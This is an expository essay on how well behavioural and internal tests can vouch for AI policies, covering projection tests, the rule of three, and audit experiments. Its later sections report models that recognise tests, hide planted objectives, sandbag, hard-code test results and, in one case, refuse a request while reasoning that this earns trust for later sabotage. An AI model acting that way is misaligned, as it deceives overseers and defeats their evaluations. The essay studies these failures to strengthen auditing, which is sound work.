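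$PR = \dfrac{(10 + 0.01)^2}{10 + 0.01^2} = \dfrac{100.2001}{10.0001} \approx 10.02$.

Without the eleventh direction, the ratio would be exactly 10. Including it raises even the effective rank to only about 10.06. The top ten components hold 99.9% of the variance, so any ordinary cut-off would discard the eleventh.

On that one input, however, the rare activity is about 30 times as large as the typical combined length of the other ten, which is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, so it could easily determine the action. A jump to only 1 would be enough if the rest of the network were sensitive enough to this direction, and the participation ratio would then be 10.000002.

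The exact figure of 10.02 assumes a practically unlimited recording. A recording of 1,000 inputs would almost certainly miss the rare input and give 10. If it happened to include the input once, the eleventh direction would have a variance of about 10 in that sample:

| Recording | Variance of the rare direction | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the rare input | 0 | 10 | 10 |
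| Unlimited, with the rare input in proportion | 0.01 | 10.02 | 10.06 |
| 1,000 inputs, one of them the rare input | about 10 | 3.6 | 6.3 |

In the last case, finding an extra direction makes the policy look simpler, because one direction accounts for half of the variance. So an evaluator looking for rare signals should check the largest values along each direction as well as the variance. This only helps if the recording includes the rare input.

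### Keeping only the top directions

A direct way to check the second claim of the inference is to remove everything outside the top $k$ directions and see whether the policy still does the same things. Let $\bar{h}$ be the average activity of a layer, and let the columns of $V_k$ be its top $k$ principal components. The evaluator replaces the activity $h$ with

$h_k = \bar{h} + V_k V_k^\top (h - \bar{h})$

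and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the top $k$ directions from one set of inputs, and run the test on others.
2. Compare the actions of the original and the projected policy one by one, not just their average scores.
3. Repeat the comparison in unusual situations, and report the worst disagreement as well as the average.
4. If the policy acts over many steps, let the projected version run for a whole episode, because small differences can build up.

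Anyone who claims that $k$ directions control a policy should report the result of this test. In the rare-signal example, projecting onto ten directions would leave the action unchanged on 999,999 of every million inputs but could change it completely on the remaining one.

Lampinen and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on their network with the easy and hard features. When they kept only the top two components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but it was no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, accuracy held up better on the hard feature than on the easy one.

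That test used ordinary inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) also tested unusual ones. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets of 20 types. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They projected the vectors that determine which positions the second layer attends to, and compared the model's predictions before and after the projection.

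On bracket patterns from the training data, four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly 100% of the original model's predictions. On new patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the projected model often gave different answers. With eight dimensions, the projected model did worse than the original on some strings with deeper nesting than in training. The top directions seem to have captured coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but not the finer distinctions that the original model used in new cases.

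Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in slightly larger models trained to complete Java code, where they simplified one attention head at a time. The worst case was a head that helps to copy names from earlier in the code. With that head reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the model made the same prediction as the original 75% of the time on repeated names in Java, and as little as 61% of the time in languages it had not seen. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so unusual inputs don't always expose a difference.

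A simplified policy can also do better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues restricted the bracket model's attention to the highest-scoring position, it became slightly more accurate on deeply nested strings. This mismatch is more dangerous for an evaluator, who might find no failures in the simplified policy and wrongly conclude that the original has none.

The models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time, leaving the rest intact. Simplifying a whole layer could well produce larger differences. They also computed the directions from training data alone, and suggest that including unusual examples might reduce the gap. Some gap could remain, since a direction can have little variance even on a broad set of inputs.

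### Does the test create unnatural states?

Projection can put a network into states that never occur by themselves, and its behaviour there may have little to do with how it normally works. Suppose a layer's activity lies on the curve $z_2 = z_1^2$, with $z_1$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The first direction holds about 79% of the variance, and $z_1$ alone is enough to locate the state. A later unit computes

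$\max(0,\ 2z_1 - 1 - z_2)$.

On the curve $z_2 = z_1^2$, the expression $2z_1 - 1 - z_2$ equals $-(z_1 - 1)^2$, which is never positive, so the unit always outputs zero. Keeping only the first direction and setting $z_2$ to its average of ⅓ moves the state $(1, 1)$ to $(1, ⅓)$, where the unit outputs ⅔. If this unit affects the action, the projected policy will behave differently, even though $z_1$ already determines $z_2$ on the curve. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the policy needs more than $k$ coordinates.

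Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this kind of shift is common. Three popular ways of editing a network's activity all moved it measurably away from its natural distribution. Filling in the discarded directions with values from another real input may not avoid the problem, because a mixture of two natural states can be unnatural. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin, taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc.

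Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless shifts, which do not affect the rest of the network (as with output-null activity), from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that normal inputs never use. Such a pathway could still produce the expected action, so a projected policy might pass a behavioural test without using its normal pathways.

Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this can happen by planting hidden pathways in language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' ordinary behaviour didn't change. On a task about gender, a method that searches for directions that produce a desired answer relied mainly on the planted pathways in 81–100% of its successes. The top-$k$ test is probably less vulnerable because it chooses directions by variance rather than by the answer they produce, but it has no safeguard against activating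 a hidden pathway by accident.

An evaluator can check how far the projected states are from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for three other kinds of intervention. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths were within the normal range. The high cosine similarity is weak evidence here, because 95% of pairs of activations from different trials at the same position had similarities of 0.997 or more. Making the same edits at the next token position was a better check. These edits moved the activity there about as far from normal but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption can't explain the result. For a projection test, an evaluator could similarly disturb the activity by the same amount in other directions and see whether the actions change as much.

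Grant and colleagues also reduced the problem, without losing accuracy, by penalising unnatural states when they trained their interventions. Retraining the policy with the projection in place, as Todorov and Sabatelli did, would make the projected states natural, but the evaluator would then be testing a different policy.

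## What behavioural tests can guarantee

Random testing can predict a policy's average performance and put an upper bound on its failure rate, regardless of how many dimensions the policy uses. Ruling out every failure is much harder, and the difficulty depends heavily on the number of dimensions.

### Averages and consistency

Suppose a policy succeeds in 97% of 10,000 randomly drawn situations. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.97 \times 0.03/10{,}000}$, or about 0.17 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 96.7% to 97.3%. This calculation does not depend on the number of units in the policy.

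A model can score well on average and still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants.

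The single-try success rate is the right measure for someone who asks one question and can check the answer. Consistency matters more in an automated process. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, a sequence of 100 steps succeeds only about 5% of the time.

Neither figure is an error rate for everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the set is harder than ordinary use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the average probably overstates the error rate on text-only questions.

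### The rule of three

Now suppose a policy passes every test. If it fails in a randomly drawn situation with probability $p$, its chance of passing $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, derives an upper limit on $p$ by setting this chance to 5%:

$(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$.

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is nearly $-p$, which gives

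$p \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$.

By the rule of three, an evaluator who runs 10,000 tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This isn't the same as a 95% probability that the rate is lower, which would also depend on what the evaluator had reason to believe before testing. A single failure in the 10,000 tests would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000.

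The derivation of the rule of three doesn't depend on dimension, smoothness or the policy's internals. The rule works for any policy that doesn't change between tests, while the identification theorems require the evaluator to know the family of possible policies.

However, the limit is weak for rare failures. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million clean tests. A policy that fails on one input in a million, like the earlier one with a rare signal, would have a 99% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. A policy that fails on 3 inputs in 10,000 and handles a million situations a day would fail 300 times a day.

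The tests also have to be independent, and large test sets often consist of many variations on a few scenarios. If there are $m$ variations of each scenario and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of tests is

$\dfrac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, apply this correction for correlated tests to an experiment that audited 24 flawed models three times each. The three audits of a model always agreed, so the correlation $\rho$ was 1 and the 72 audits counted as 24. If prompts from the same scenario also always gave the same result, 10,000 prompts made from 100 scenarios would count as only 100 tests, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.03% to 3%. With a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 920 tests, for a limit of 0.33%. An evaluator who has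 seen no failures can't estimate $\rho$ from the results, because the results are all the same, and has to judge it from how the scenarios were made.

Finally, the evaluator has to notice failures when they happen. If the grading method catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

### Covering every situation

To rule out failure altogether, an evaluator might try to cover all possible situations with a grid. Suppose $d$ numbers describe a situation, each between 0 and 1, so the situations fill a $d$-dimensional unit cube. The evaluator divides every axis into ten intervals of length 0.1 and tests the centre of each small cell. That takes $10^d$ tests:

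| Dimensions | Tests | Time at a million tests per second | Largest distance to a tested point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.0001 seconds | 0.07 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | 0.11 |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 2.8 hours | 0.16 |
| 20 | $10^{20}$ | 3.2 million years | 0.22 |

Exhaustive testing is already infeasible at twenty dimensions, which would be low for a language model with thousands of units per layer. Twenty is about the highest TwoNN estimate for the models in Mabrok's comparison.

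Even a complete grid proves nothing about the gaps between its points unless behaviour changes smoothly. To make this precise, let $m(x)$ be the safety margin in situation $x$, such as the distance between two aircraft minus the required minimum. A negative margin is a failure. The condition is that for some known constant $L$,

$|m(x) - m(y)| \le L\,\lVert x - y \rVert$

for every pair of situations $x$ and $y$. This is the Lipschitz condition that Schulte and Rügamer applied to the layers of a network, here applied to the outcome of a test. With a spacing of 0.1, no situation is further than $0.05\sqrt{d}$ from a tested one. So if the margin at every tested point is greater than $0.05\,L\sqrt{d}$, there is no failure anywhere in the cube.

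With $L = 2$, the tested margins must exceed 0.22 in five dimensions and 0.45 in twenty. To get as close to every situation in twenty dimensions as in five, the evaluator would have to halve the spacing between tests, which would require $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$, tests.

The tests can't establish $L$, because a narrow spike of bad behaviour between grid points would leave every result unchanged. $L$ has to come from another source, such as the physics of the system or the network's weights. The value derived from the weights is often too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can stretch distances by a factor of at most 2, the best general bound for the whole network is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and the required margin in five dimensions is about 115. The network may stretch distances far less than that, but the evaluator would have to prove it. For a language model, smoothness is hard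 even to define, since adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse the right response.

Even if a policy's internal state has few dimensions, an evaluator needs to cover the situations the policy could face, which may have many more. Covering the internal states is not enough, because whether an action is right depends on the situation as well as on the internal state. Suppose a self-driving car's network produces the same internal state for a green light and for an unusual red one. A test with the green light covers that state, and the car correctly drives on, but it will also drive on at the red light.

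Knowing something about the policy's structure can make the problem manageable. Liu and Yang trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare from 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure. They planted a flaw in each of 24 copies and asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to audit the models using only their predictions. If each input had ten levels, testing every combination would take $10^{25}$ queries. But these models were close to sums of effects from single inputs and pairs of inputs. There are 300 pairs, so testing every input alone and every pair would take only about 30,000 queries.

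The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also wrote a formula for each model, typically with 128 terms, that reproduced the model's predictions on the log-odds scale with an average $R^2$ of 0.976. When Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of two neural networks, its formulas for those networks were hardly better ($R^2$ of 0.951 with the weights, compared with 0.947 without them).

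This is good evidence that behaviour alone can be enough to understand a fairly simple model and find its large flaws. However, the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, and the flaws were large. For example, the patient groups whose risk Liu and Yang made the model underestimate contained 6–13% of patients. The one flaw the auditor missed was the smallest of its kind. A flaw that affected one patient in 100,000 would barely change the $R^2$, so even a formula that fits very well doesn't rule it out.

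### When conditions change

The rule of three applies to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. If the mix of situations changes, a weaker guarantee still holds as long as the change is limited. If no situation is more than $w$ times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most $w$ times the rate in testing, because each failure becomes at most $w$ times as common. With $w = 20$, a limit of 3 in 10,000 becomes 60 in 10,000.

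Behavioural tests guarantee less when the policy meets new kinds of situation in use. If 1% of the situations in use are of a kind that never appeared in the tests, the policy could fail in all of them, so passing more tests can't bring the upper limit on its failure rate below 1%. People who look for failures on purpose can drastically change the mix of situations, because they repeat whatever makes the policy fail.

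Estimates of dimension have the same weakness, which Singh and colleagues' simulated fish illustrated when they foraged in larger groups. If no probe excites a direction, the variance along it is zero, whether or not the policy can use that direction. An evaluator who finds seven dimensions in testing therefore has no evidence that an eighth won't matter under new conditions.

Drawing the tests from real use may not be enough to solve the problem for language models, because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

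### Tests that a model recognises

In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading language models to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent.

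*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer tests and 12 models, using 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

These scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted, because the experimenters asked it directly, so Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, assuming the models answered honestly. Some of the clues also had little to do with testing. The identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11% of the variation in ratings, and every judging model rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like.

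Some models also say, without being asked, that they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing somebody for a crime. Anthropic explained in the system card (the developer's report on a model's testing), quoted by Willison (2025), that the model often said it recognised the scenarios and that its behaviour in them might not be representative of real extreme situations.

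Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Li and colleagues measured only recognition, but they cite several experiments in which strengthening or removing directions in a model's activity related to test awareness changed its safety-relevant behaviour. This shows a causal effect, at least under intervention, but its size in ordinary testing is less clear. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

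A model that detects a test might behave better because it is being observed, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

When a model recognises tests, fewer of them count towards the rule of three. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 10,000 tests and behaves differently whenever it does. Only the other 1,000 are informative about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. This limit holds only if the unrecognised tests are typical of real use. The evaluator usually won't know which tests went unrecognised, and running more tests of the same recognisable kind won't help.

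### Audits with and without access to internals

If behaviour in tests can be misleading, an evaluator might do better with access to a model's internals or training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested this by training a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its responses, did not find it.

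One team's failure is weak evidence that behaviour alone wasn't enough. The successful teams also had access to both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

AI agents can play the same game many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to success. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be somewhat too high.

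Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got a different result in a larger experiment, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and also trained them not to confess. An investigating agent could chat with the model in every run, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

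With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had a second language model write many varied prompts for the target, without using its internals, and raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. Every tool that used internals did worse. One of them, which steered the model's activity towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

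How a model acquired its behaviour affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool did. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest models, which had learned it from example conversations and had been trained more strongly against confessing, the success rate averaged only 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

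These results may differ from those of Marks and colleagues partly because the tools in *AuditBench* didn't include the training data. Different models and hidden behaviours could also explain the difference. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that the results of all such games can vary a lot with how the experimenters implanted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

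Someone who deliberately plants a behaviour can also make it infeasible to find by testing, as *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) illustrates.

### What internal methods miss

These results are evidence that an evaluator cannot always look inside a model to find what behavioural tests miss. Sheshadri and colleagues describe models that praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed them but treated other people normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behaviour, but making the model write the user's side of the conversation did. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how it treated people from different companies. The agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

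In other cases the internals contained useful evidence. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when they discussed specific laws. On one such model, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activity down into more interpretable features. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that only varied the prompts.

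The investigator agent may be part of the problem. When it audited a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of test inputs and outputs, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use such tools. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that current internal tools such as activation oracles don't give auditing agents clear gains.

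Human auditors using internal methods have also failed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify which ones. The second team classified only one of the five correctly using behavioural tests and probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified two correctly when it could also fine-tune the models.

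The behavioural tests failed because the underperforming models imitated a weaker model well. The probes showed more promise but were still vulnerable. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that the models could also have distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which made the task harder. Five models are too few to rank the methods, but enough to show that access to internals doesn't guarantee success.

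### Evidence lost in a summary

Sometimes behavioural tests reveal a problem, but the evidence is lost when the results are summarised. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, along with average scores and a written report for each model. A human auditor who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to examine the results.

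The auditor identified all five models correctly, but the average scores and the reports clearly flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained plenty of evidence against the other two, and the scores for those transcripts were almost always correct. But all five models occasionally misbehaved erratically, and the few clear cases of sabotage hardly changed the average. For example, if 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04.

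The auditor found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The largest values were the informative ones, as with rare signals in a policy's activity, so a behavioural summary for safety should include the worst cases as well as the averages.

These saboteurs were relatively easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. Even so, one of them took an action that looked fine in isolation. When an employee in a simulated conversation pressed it to release another AI model without authorisation, it refused, as a trustworthy model would have. But in its written reasoning before refusing, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, considered that the request might be a test, and noted that refusing could earn it trust and more autonomy for later sabotage.
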